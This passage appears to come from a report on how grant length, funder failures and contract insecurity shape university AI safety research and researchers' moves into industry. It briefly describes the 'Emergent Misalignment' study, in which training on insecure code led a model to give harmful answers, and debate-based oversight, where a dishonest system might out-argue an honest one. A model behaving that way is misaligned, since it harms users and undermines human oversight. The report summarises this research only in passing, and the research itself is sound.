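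When a fund goes bankrupt, how much a group loses depends heavily on when its grant was due to be paid. If the fund pays a three-year, $90,000 grant in equal yearly instalments and fails after the first payment, the group loses $60,000. A longer grant is little help in that case, because more of it is still unpaid. If the fund pays the full grant at the start, the group can keep its assistants employed for longer.

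A group may have to return a donation it has already received if the donor goes bankrupt, because the bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover payments it made before it failed. Stanford, for example, agreed in 2023 to return about $5.5 million in gifts, mostly for pandemic research, from FTX's foundation and related companies. If a PI has already spent such a gift on salaries, the university might have to find the money elsewhere.

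The collapse also affected groups that had never applied to the fund. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but it paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how to respond. A PI at another university whose grant was due to end that winter therefore faced more competition and a more cautious funder.

The Future of Humanity Institute had also hoped for FTX money. Ough describes staff from its building travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based, during the summer of 2022. By then the institute had been under a hiring freeze for two years, so FTX's collapse can't have been the main reason for its decline.

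### Federal grant cancellations

The US government's grant cancellations in 2025 affected AI safety mainly through disputes with whole universities. That spring, the NSF ended more than 1,500 grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Research on AI-generated misinformation overlaps with AI safety, but the NSF didn't say it wanted to stop funding AI safety itself.

Harvard and UCLA were more exposed to federal funding cuts. They led the two generative AI projects that the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme funded in 2023. In May 2025, the NSF and other agencies cancelled grants across Harvard during a political dispute with the university. A federal judge ruled in September that the cancellations were unlawful, and the government appealed. At the end of July, the NSF suspended about 300 grants at UCLA. About two weeks later, another judge ordered it to restore them.

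It is unclear whether either AI safety project was among the grants affected. If so, the Harvard team could have gone without federal money for several months during the project's second year, even though nobody had objected to its research. The UCLA team would have gone without money for two weeks, less than the 30-day delays that Tham and colleagues studied in biomedicine. But its staff wouldn't have known how long the gap would last, and some may have started looking for other jobs immediately.

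No university AI safety group is known to have closed because of these cancellations. The slowdown in new NSF awards may harm the field more, because it affects groups at every university and courts cannot restore grants that were never awarded.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | What happened | Was a funder willing to pay? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in 2024 | Yes, at least until 2021 | Host withdrew |
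| Centre for the Governance of AI | Left Oxford in 2021, then grew | Yes | Host wouldn't allow its director a second job |
| Global Priorities Institute | Closed in 2025 | Unclear | No public reason |
| FTX Future Fund grantees | Lost promised grants | The original funder couldn't | Funder failed |
| Researchers at Harvard and UCLA | Lost federal money until courts intervened | The government had stopped | Funder withdrew |

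It isn't clear that any of these groups shrank or closed simply because a grant ended and they couldn't find another. Such cases could still easily outnumber all of those in the table, because they are less likely to be recorded than the closure of a large institute, whose staff write histories and are interviewed by journalists. When a professor's only AI safety grant ends, one postdoc leaves, the professor moves on to a different subject, and nobody announces that the group has closed.

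Each cause also requires a different kind of protection. A reserve or a second funder would have helped the FTX grantees, but the Future of Humanity Institute already had money it couldn't use. Its staff needed a host that could employ them and had agreed to do so beyond the next contract.

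## Do short grants discourage long-term basic research?

Short grants probably do discourage some long-term basic research, mainly among people whose own jobs depend on the grant. A longer grant does little for a researcher who still has to produce results within a year or two to stay employed. Basic research here means work aimed at general understanding, such as a theory of when a trained AI system will behave differently in new situations. Such work may take years to produce anything useful. Nobody seems to have measured how grant length affects it in AI safety, so the evidence comes from economic theory, a laboratory experiment, and studies of biomedical scientists and of professors in all fields.

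### Manso's model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how an employer can encourage a worker to try new methods. In each of two periods, the worker tries a method, which succeeds or fails. A conventional method has a known chance of success, and a new method initially has a lower one. If the new method works in the first period, the worker learns that it is more likely than the conventional method to work again. If it fails, the worker goes back to the conventional method.

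Suppose a conventional method succeeds with probability p, and a new one with probability q on the first try and r on the second if the first succeeded. Using the conventional method twice gives 2p successes on average. Trying the new one first, and switching to the conventional method if it fails, gives q + qr + (1 − q)p. The new method is therefore worth trying if q is more than p/(1 + r − p). If p is 50% and r is 80%, for example, q has to be above about 38%. Starting with a new method that has a 40% chance of success gives 1.02 successes on average, against 1.00 for using the conventional one twice.

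Now suppose the employer dismisses anybody who fails in the first period. The new method gives an average of 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.72 successes, and the conventional one gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. A worker who earns a bonus for each success will now choose the conventional method, although the new one was better when workers kept their jobs after failing.

In the full model, the employer can't see which method the worker uses, and the worker may be tempted to do nothing. Manso found that the best contract for encouraging new methods pays nothing extra for early success but pays well for success in both periods. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure. Under this contract, a worker who fails early and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse.

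In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages people from doing nothing, but it also pushes them towards the conventional method. It does the most harm when the new method takes much more effort than the conventional one, which is probably true of most basic research.

Manso also proved that a series of short contracts is worse at encouraging new methods than the best long contract. An employer who has to settle pay after each period can reward early success, which favours the conventional method, or early failure, which favours doing nothing. If the new method takes enough extra effort, the worker won't try it under any series of short contracts. For work that repeats a known method, short contracts do just as well as long ones.

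A PI with a two-year grant is in much the same position as Manso's employer with short contracts. She may want to give a postdoc four years to solve a hard problem, but her grant covers only the first two. Manso gives tenure as an example of the opposite arrangement, because researchers who know they will keep their jobs can risk trying ideas that will probably fail.

The model fits a research group only roughly. A postdoc's salary doesn't rise with each success, and the main reward for good work is a better job later, usually with a different employer. So a PI with secure funding can tolerate a postdoc's early failures but can't do much to guarantee the later reward.

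### A postdoc with two possible projects

Suppose a new postdoc is choosing between two projects. The safe one has a 90% chance of producing an ordinary result each year. The basic one produces nothing for three years and then has a 40% chance of a result worth ten ordinary ones. Over three years, the safe project is worth 2.7 ordinary results on average and the basic project 4.0.

The PI will review the postdoc's contract at month 18 and can extend it only if there is a result to show the funder. The postdoc has a 90% chance of passing this review on the safe project, but is certain to fail it on the basic project and would leave halfway through the work without a result.

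| | Safe project | Basic project |
|---|---|---|
| Average value if three years are guaranteed | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Chance of a result by month 18 | 90% | 0% |
| Average value if the job ends at month 18 without a result | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one result after three guaranteed years | 99.9% | 40% |

A more lenient review would make the basic project more attractive, but it would be the better choice on average only if the PI kept a postdoc with no results about two-thirds of the time or more.

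The last row of the table is a problem even without a review. If the postdoc needs at least one result to get the next job, the basic project carries a 60% chance of producing none. Many people would reasonably turn the project down, even with a three-year contract and a patient PI.

A funder that pays for ten postdocs to work on separate basic projects can expect four large results, worth 40 ordinary ones, compared with 27 from ten safe projects. The chance that all ten basic projects fail is 0.6%. A funder can therefore want basic research while every postdoc it pays has good reason to avoid it.

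These figures depend on the large result being worth ten small ones. If it were worth less than about seven, the safe project would be better for everybody. Real basic projects also tend to produce something publishable along the way, and many postdocs work on a safe project and a risky one at once.

A longer post makes it easier to combine safe work with basic research. With five years, the postdoc could spend two on safe work, pass the review, and then start the three-year basic project. The five years would be worth 5.8 ordinary results on average, compared with 4.5 for safe work alone.

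### An experiment with lemonade stands

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory on people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, they chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so anyone who moved there was likely to earn less at first.

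The researchers paid the groups in different ways and warned two of them that the experiment would stop after ten rounds if profits were too low.

| How participants earned money | Share who finished at, or found, the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with a possible early end and a payment if it came | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds, with a possible early end and no payment | 45% |
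| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

The participants who could be stopped early without compensation were the most like a postdoc with a mid-contract review. They had the same reward for later success as the top group, but only 45% of them found the best location. Paying participants who were stopped early closed more than half of the gap with the top group.

Security alone worked less well than security combined with a later reward. People on a fixed wage could experiment freely, and many did, but only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group that earned a share of later profits.

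Because the researchers set the pay, the differences between groups are good evidence that the pay caused them. But each of the three main groups had only about 50 people, a session took about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. The experiment was also designed so that a better location existed, whereas a mathematician who spends three years looking for a proof doesn't know whether there is one.

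### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, and within four years he had strong evidence that it would work. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

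*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with Capecchi's story because he took such a large risk. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if the results hadn't come in time. Scientists who took the same kind of risk and failed are much less well known. Capecchi also had about four years to get results. On a two-year grant, he might have had to apply for renewal before he had any.

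The researchers then studied a funder that encourages such gambles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists for several years at a time and lets them change direction freely. Most of the scientists in the study had a five-year first term. Those who lost their funding got two more years of reduced support, so they didn't have to close their labs at once.

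The institute was lenient at first and stricter later. About 15% of the scientists lost their funding at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost it at the second. Recent achievements made little difference to scientists' chances at the first review but a clear difference at the second. This is close to Manso's recommendation to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the institute's scientists before the appointments, and left out people in either group who had no good match in the other. They compared how much each group's output changed.

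The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 97% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Their research moved further from their earlier topics, and a wider range of journals cited it.

The increase in failures is evidence that the scientists were taking bigger risks. If the institute had just picked people who were about to become more successful, there would be less reason to expect them to publish more bad papers as well as more good ones.

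For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The institute's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. This delay matters for AI safety funders because a funder that gave two-year grants and judged them at the end would have seen no benefit, even if the same scientists later did much better work.

The study doesn't show that longer grants caused the improvement. The institute's scientists also had larger budgets, more freedom, better feedback and more prestige, and the selection committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The institute's scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

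About 15% of the institute's scientists had a first term of only three years, the same length as many grants to AI safety professors. Comparing them with colleagues on longer terms wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because length depended on academic rank and the people on three-year terms were also the most junior. The institute has since extended its terms from five years to seven, and says the extra stability lets researchers take more risks.

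Every scientist in the study ran a lab and was tenured or on a path to tenure. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News. The institute could give lab heads that assurance. It's less clear that postdocs in the same labs felt free to fail, since their contracts depended on both the institute and the lab head.

Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) put more emphasis on checking progress. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, they argue that paying grants in stages is an effective way to make sure researchers use the money productively. The two views are compatible, because the Howard Hughes programme also has stages, but its first serious test of results comes much later than the end of a typical AI safety grant.

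### What professors say they would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. In the survey described earlier, they asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant that could be spent on any research. The grant's amount and length were chosen at random, from $100,000 to $2 million and from two to ten years. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

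| Possible change | Share of professors who picked it |
|---|---|
| Make current projects larger | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

On average, professors offered longer grants were no more likely to choose riskier projects. But in one version of the analysis, doubling a grant's length made tenured professors about 3 percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects, and untenured professors about 4 points less likely. The fall among untenured professors could be partly chance, but the difference between the two groups is better supported, because it also appeared when the researchers used another method.

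Both groups became less interested in speed. Myers and Tham take this as a sign that researchers rush to publish partly because they need to win the next grant. Longer grants had no clear effect on accuracy, so the study offers little evidence that they would make research more reliable.

Larger grants had a different effect from longer ones. Professors who were shown larger grants were more likely to expand their current projects and less likely to start in a new direction. A bigger grant may therefore not help a funder that wants a group to try an unfamiliar problem.

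All these effects are small. Changes of the size that funders usually make, such as lengthening a grant by 15% to 30%, move the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. People in AI safety often discuss larger changes, such as going from two years to five. The same estimates imply that this would raise interest in risky projects by only about 4 points among tenured professors and lower it by about 5 points among untenured professors.

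The difference between tenured and untenured professors was much larger. With an average grant, about 59% of tenured professors chose riskier projects, compared with 47% of untenured professors. Tenured professors are also older and more established, so job security may not explain the whole difference. But no realistic change in grant length came close to closing the gap.

### Why professors wouldn't pay much for extra time

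Myers and Tham also asked each professor how large a longer grant would need to be to seem as good as a short grant of a certain size. On average, the short grant was worth $782,000 over three and a half years, and professors would have accepted $607,000 over eight years instead.

The researchers estimated that an average professor would give up $50,000 to $57,000, or about 7% of the grant, for one more year. They described a grant's value to a professor as roughly A^0.77 × D^0.23, where A is the amount and D is the number of years, so a 1% increase in money is worth three to four times as much as a 1% increase in time.

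Under this formula, a typical AI safety professor might find a three-year grant of $330,000 as attractive as a five-year grant of about $283,000. The first provides $110,000 a year, enough for about one postdoc, and the second provides $57,000, enough for half of one. Professors don't want to give up much more than that, since a longer grant with less money means a smaller group.

When the NIH introduced longer but smaller grants in 2015, some scientists welcomed the extra stability, while others warned that labs might have to lay people off. Extending a grant without adding money can therefore mean cutting some jobs to fund others for longer.

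The survey also left out postdocs, who might gladly accept a lower salary for two more years of work. Its results show only what extra time is worth to professors, who have permanent jobs or at least longer contracts than postdocs. In conversations with the researchers, professors often said that a longer grant would let them offer staff longer contracts.

Professors who can raise money easily have less reason to care how long one grant lasts, because they expect to get another. The 20% of professors in the sample who valued time most would give up about $71,000 for an extra year, compared with $44,000 for the 20% who valued it least. An AI safety PI with only one likely funder would probably be closer to those who valued time most.

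### What this means for people without tenure

Untenured professors' answers are the best available, though imperfect, guide to how research staff might behave. Professors outside the tenure track had contracts averaging about two and a half years, and those on the track were about two and a half years from their tenure decision. An eight-year grant doesn't change much for someone whose employer will judge their work in the third year.

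Professors outside the tenure track are the closest match to research scientists, and they were the least inclined to take risks in response to longer grants. If the same is true in AI safety, doubling the length of a foundation's grant might not change what the staff work on unless the university also gave them longer contracts.

Even so, the survey has serious limits. Only 3.3% of the people emailed completed it, although their publication and funding records were similar to those of the rest. Respondents described what they would do with an imaginary grant, so they risked nothing by sounding adventurous. They also had to choose two changes, so the survey can show which strategies became relatively more popular but not how much more risk anyone would take.

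A more important limit for funders is that the professors didn't choose which grants to apply for. Myers and Tham suspect that the length of a grant affects who applies more than how the winners behave. A five-year call for alignment theory might attract a mathematician who would have ignored a one-year call. Such newcomers could change the field's research a great deal, even if longer grants had no effect on people already in it.

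### Research before and after tenure

Publication records provide some evidence of what researchers do when their jobs become secure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed American professors before and after tenure and found that they produced more novel, high-risk research afterwards. The change happened around the year of tenure, even though the professors received tenure at different points in their careers, so aging alone doesn't explain it.

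This supports the professors' answers to Myers and Tham. But Tripodi and colleagues also found that professors published fewer highly cited papers after tenure. Possible reasons are that novel work takes longer to attract citations, that tenured professors often have more administrative duties, and that some people take less care when nobody can dismiss them.

The Howard Hughes scientists took more risks too, but they produced more highly cited papers, possibly because they still faced a demanding review later, while tenured researchers face no later test. That would fit the lemonade experiment, in which people on a fixed wage did worse than those who could earn a reward in the second half. The institute's larger budgets are an equally plausible explanation.

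*Funding Model and Creativity in Science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018), a study from Japan, compared research supported by competitive project grants with research supported by block funding, which universities receive in bulk and distribute themselves. Projects with competitive grants were more novel on average, but among junior researchers and women they were less novel than projects with block funding.

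Block funding is a form of hard money, so the Japanese results are relevant to the choice between a university's own budget and outside grants. They don't isolate the effect of grant length, because competitive grants also involve reviewers, who may be less willing to trust an unusual proposal from somebody they haven't heard of. Mike Lauer, who began overseeing the NIH's grants to outside researchers in 2015 and left the agency in 2025, also argues for block grants in Statecraft's *What’s Wrong with NIH Grants?*, because he thinks they could pay for more breakthroughs.

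Fast Grants was a private programme that funded Covid-19 research, often within days of an application. Its founders, Collison, Cowen and Hsu, surveyed recipients, and *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they wished.

That is a much bigger effect than the 1 or 2 points in Myers and Tham's survey, but the questions were different. The Fast Grants recipients were thinking about freedom to choose their topics, and the programme surveying them had given them money with few conditions. Myers and Tham's professors could spend the imaginary grant on any project, and only its size and length varied. The surveys suggest that conditions on what a grant can pay for hold scientists back more than its end date does.

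### Experiments and theory in alignment research

Short grants suit many experiments on current AI models. In February 2025, for example, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One of the models they used was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outside researchers had been able to train in this way only since August 2024, so they did that part of the work within about six months. The project raised basic questions about how models learn, and a postdoc on a one-year contract could finish one like it.

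Theoretical work can take much longer. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which might let the judge supervise systems more capable than any person. But an honest system might need far more computing power to defend a true answer than a dishonest one would need to attack it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published methods in 2023 that avoid this problem in some settings, and further work in 2025 dealt with arguments too complicated for either side to check.

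The research took seven years and continued as Irving moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute. None of those employers paid him from two-year university grants. A university postdoc who started on the computing problem in 2018 and took as long as the field did would have needed two or three contracts to reach the 2023 result.

But a university could have paid for much of this work with short grants, because each paper was useful by itself. Projects with no publishable intermediate results, such as a search for the right mathematical definition of a goal or of deception, are the hardest to fund this way. If AI tools make proofs much quicker, some theoretical projects will fit into a one-year grant, though finding the right question may still take years.

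Tenured professors also need little funding to work on theory, since they already have a salary and mainly need time to think. The economists and physicists who won Alignment Project grants can spend 18 months on an idea that fails and still have a job, but a postdoc on the same project may not. Under short grants, senior researchers might therefore still pursue ambitious theory, while the postdocs they hire work on the parts most likely to become papers. This prediction is based on the studies of professors, and nobody seems to have tested it in AI safety.

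The academic hiring schedule gives postdocs even less time to produce results than their contracts do. Suppose a postdoc starts a two-year contract in September 2026 and wants a faculty job by September 2028. Most applications will be due in autumn 2027. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, usually has a May deadline and announces decisions in September. To have a NeurIPS paper accepted before applying, the postdoc would need to submit it in May 2027, about eight months into the job.

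A three-year contract would extend those eight months to about 20. Someone who spent three years on a theoretical project could apply in autumn 2029 with an unpublished paper and start a new job in September 2030, four years after arriving. None of the AI safety posts in the sampled advertisements lasts that long.

### What researchers and funders say about work left undone

Few researchers have described alignment projects that they abandoned or never proposed because grants were too short. The clearest account is of the Future of Humanity Institute's early years, when the need for money changed what staff worked on, though the conditions on those grants may have mattered more than their length.

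John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works outside universities, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field favours problems on which people can make visible progress over the problems that matter most. Short grants could contribute to this, because a PI has to show progress to win the next one. But Wentworth was mainly criticising what attracts attention and new researchers to the field, and his argument would also apply to groups with long grants.

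Funders have discussed hiring more than risk, as Open Philanthropy did when it gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI five years of support. The UK AI Security Institute's rule against funding full doctorates may have affected long projects more directly, but it is unclear how many students changed their research questions because of it.

Lists of funded projects can't show whether short grants discourage long-term research, because they leave out ideas that nobody submitted. A professor applying to a call with a 12-month limit will probably propose a 12-month project, even if they also have an idea for a four-year one. To measure the effect, a funder could ask applicants what they would propose with twice as long, or offer randomly chosen winners more time to spend the same money. No AI safety funder appears to have published the results of either.

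## Do insecure contracts drive researchers out of universities?

Insecure contracts push some researchers out of universities, but in AI they probably matter less than company pay and the chance to work on the most advanced models. Some people leave secure jobs too. Douglas Hanley, for example, left a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI startup (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*). Nobody seems to have measured how much each reason matters to AI safety researchers, so the best evidence comes from surveys in other fields and from employment records for AI researchers in general.

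### What early-career researchers say about leaving

The survey by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur described earlier is the largest recent one. They contacted more than 13,000 people and about 7% replied, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026). The share who expected to stay in academia fell, and the share who expected to stay in the United States dropped from 93% to 72%.

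Over those six months, people became less confident that the money would continue, even though contracts hadn't become shorter, so the survey is some evidence that insecurity makes people want to leave. But plans to stay in academia and plans to stay in the country fell by almost the same amount. Since a short contract is a reason to leave academia but not the country, this suggests that many respondents were also reacting to American politics.

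The US National Postdoctoral Association surveyed its members in May 2025. *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses* (Udesky, 2025) reports that 44% of respondents felt their post was under threat and 11% had already lost it, up from 4% in a survey a few months earlier. Only 378 of 23,000 members replied, so the 11% is about 42 people, or 0.2% of the membership. The survey can't show how many of the members who didn't reply had also lost their posts.

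Udesky interviewed Haroon Popal, a postdoctoral neuroscientist in Maryland, who kept checking the funder's website as his grant was listed first as expired and then as due to expire the next month. He took a job at a biotech company before anyone ended his post, saying, "I wasn't going to stick around to be terminated."

| Survey | Replies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| US biomedical PhD students and postdocs, March 2025 | 916 of over 13,000 | 44% likely to stay in academia, against 66% six months earlier |
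| US postdoctoral association, May 2025 | 378 of 23,000 | 44% felt their post was under threat |
| UK early-career physicists, 2026 | 457 | 8% in the worst-affected subjects would recommend a UK research career |

The British figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Physics postdocs ‘losing faith in UK careers’ after STFC cuts* (2026) and covers particle physics, astrophysics and nuclear science, where postdoc funding had fallen. People who advise others against a career may still stay in it themselves.

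Leaving academia is also common. The Transmitter describes a study in which about 41% of postdocs left. Karnes reports that only about a third of people with PhDs work in academia, based on more than 25,000 responses from graduates of 75 American universities. An AI safety group that loses two of its five postdocs to jobs outside academia is therefore close to the average for postdocs, and its contracts may be no worse than those elsewhere.

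### How many AI researchers leave universities?

Akcigit and colleagues matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records from 2001 to 2021. The share of university AI researchers under 40 who left for other employers each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, almost one in five would leave within three years. For researchers of all ages, the yearly rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. About 70% of those who left stayed out of universities over the following five years.

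The study counts every employer outside higher education as industry, so a Berkeley postdoc who joined a safety nonprofit would count as moving to industry. It also covers only the period before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and departures may have become more common since.

Most of the growth after 2017 came from young researchers joining companies that were more than 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Google now fits that description, but OpenAI and Anthropic are too young, so the figures may be a poor guide to moves into the companies that hire many safety researchers.

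The people who leave are often the most successful. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

This is evidence that companies attract researchers more than universities push them out. An accepted paper improves someone's chances of a permanent academic job, so if insecurity were the main cause, acceptance should make people less likely to leave. But the effect was stronger for men, and women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track job after publishing. Rejected authors might also want to leave just as much but have fewer offers.

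*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) cites a much larger figure, from a model built on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. This comparison mixes the effects of youth and success. Younger researchers are more likely to be on short contracts, but they may also find it easier to move to a new city or learn a company's methods.

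### Are new PhDs still choosing companies?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures on the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. In 2022, 280 went to industry and 79 to academia. In 2024, 288 went to industry and 145 to academia, so industry's share fell from 77% to 65% even though companies hired slightly more of them. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain".

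That conclusion may be premature. The Computing Research Association, which collects these data, has since published 2025 figures covering all computing PhDs at a fixed set of departments. Industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. The figures for AI alone may have moved differently, but 2024 now looks more like an unusual year than the start of a trend.

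Data on first jobs also can't show whether insecure contracts drive people out of universities later. A graduate who started a two-year postdoc in 2024 counts as having gone into academia, even if they joined a company in 2026. But unemployment forced few graduates into industry. In 2025, only 11 of the 1,515 people with American PhDs whose first destination was known had no job.

### What the jobs pay

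Nonprofits can pay more than universities without offering longer contracts, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did with its two-year fellowships. The table compares some of the salaries mentioned earlier with averages for AI researchers in the United States.

| Job | Pay per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, UC Berkeley | At least $69,073–$79,881 | 2026 |
| Postdoc in AI security, University of Oxford | £39,424–£47,779 | 2026 |
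| Research fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI | £60,000–£80,000 | Undated |
| AI researchers at US universities, average | $77,000 (women), $93,000 (men) | 2011–2021 |
| AI researchers elsewhere in the US, average | $113,000 (women), $158,000 (men) | 2011–2021 |

The last two rows are from Akcigit and colleagues, who give pay in 2015 dollars; $158,000 then is more than $210,000 today. Both rows are averages for AI researchers of every age and speciality, so they are only a rough guide to what a company would offer a safety postdoc.

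The pay gap is much wider at the top. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that Meta had offered some highly experienced researchers seven- or eight-figure salaries, and that such offers might be raising pay for new PhDs too. Professors Fortune interviewed disagreed about whether universities were suffering a brain drain.

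Following people who move gives a fairer measure of the gain. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who left universities earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved from one university to another. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%. If a postdoc would earn $75,000 at another university, 63% more would be about $122,000. The 63% estimate covers moves between 2004 and 2018, and the increase today may be much larger.

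With pay gaps this large, researchers would have to value job security highly for it to keep them in universities. Suppose a company offers a safety researcher $300,000 a year and a university offers $75,000 a year with a guaranteed five-year contract. The company job might end at any time, but after 15 months the researcher would have earned as much as the university would pay over five years. A longer contract could still persuade someone who prefers academic work and worries mainly about having to move again in two years.

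### Computing power and access to models

AI companies also have models and computers that universities lack. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations University, and companies have stopped disclosing the training code and dataset sizes of several of the largest. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone that year.

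How much this matters depends on the research. Someone who wants to know how a company's training methods make its newest model deceptive may need to work there, so a longer university contract would do little for them. A group that studies models anyone can download needs computing time but no special access. A large computing grant, like the $2.6 million that Coefficient Giving gave Jacob Steinhardt's lab, might keep such a group in a university even on short contracts. A theorist may need neither computing time nor special access.

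### Visas

In 2024, 55% of people who earned AI software PhDs in the United States were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI, so visa rules affect much of the field. When their contracts end, these researchers can also lose the right to stay in the country. *From Promise to Precarity*, an essay on international postdocs, argues that contracts of one or two years leave them "in constant flux". In the National Postdoctoral Association survey, 21% of respondents said visa or immigration problems had affected them, and 39% were afraid to travel.

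However, visas can keep people in universities. An American university can sponsor a researcher for an H-1B work visa at any time of year, while most companies have to enter a lottery for a limited number. A foreign postdoc may therefore stay on a series of one-year contracts rather than risk moving to a company. If so, the number of people who leave understates how many would like to.

### The wish to influence companies

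Some safety researchers think they can do more good where the most advanced systems are built. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. A professor or postdoc could leave a university for the same reason.

Researchers may also leave because of their beliefs about AI. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people at leading AI companies said that "deep believers" in advanced AI often joined them from academia, and academics described universities as sceptical. A researcher who expects AI to become very powerful within a few years may feel out of place there and see little point in waiting for tenure.

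One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that the AI safety community has some prejudice against traditional academia, because much of the research it values came from elsewhere. If that is right, some postdocs will leave to join the people whose opinions they care about most, even if their university jobs are secure.

### How could anyone tell these reasons apart?

Researchers usually have several reasons to leave at once. A postdoc whose contract is ending may have a company offer with four times the salary, far more computing power, and a chance to influence a product that millions of people use. Asking her for the main reason may not help much, because people tend to give the one that sounds best. But each explanation predicts a different pattern.

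| Reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Contract length | Staff on two-year contracts leave more often than staff on five-year contracts with the same pay and computing |
| Pay | Departures rise when companies raise salaries, including among people with permanent jobs |
| Computing and models | Researchers who run large experiments leave more often than theorists |
| Visas | Citizens and foreign staff leave at different rates when the same grant ends |
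| Influence | People join companies even when the pay is no better |

The evidence on pay fits the second row, since departures and company salaries both rose in the 2010s. But AI research also began to need much more computing power that decade, so either change could have caused the rise in departures. The study of late NIH grants described earlier makes visas an unlikely explanation for most departures in biomedicine.

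The most convincing test of contract length would be an experiment. A funder could randomly assign half of its postdocs to five-year contracts and half to two-year contracts, with the same salary and computing budget. If, after five years, 30% of those given two-year contracts and 24% of those given five-year contracts had joined companies, the shorter contracts would have caused 6 of the 30 percentage points, or a fifth of the two-year group's departures.

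A cheaper option is to ask postdocs to choose between imaginary jobs. If most preferred $75,000 a year for five years to $95,000 a year for two, they would give up at least $20,000 a year for three more years of security. The answers would be hypothetical, like those in Myers and Tham's survey of professors, but they would come from the people whose jobs are at stake.

### Where have former group members gone?

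Public web pages give a few examples of where researchers went next. The first three people on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's alumni list are a postdoc who became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, a PhD student who founded the nonprofit FAR AI, and a director of partnerships who started a PhD at Oxford. Three postdocs from a language model lab at New York University became assistant professors, and three of the lab's 2024 PhD graduates joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, finished a PhD at MIT and is now an assistant professor at Harvard, according to his MATS page.

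| Former university | People | Now at a university | Now at a nonprofit | Now at a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New York University | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| MIT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

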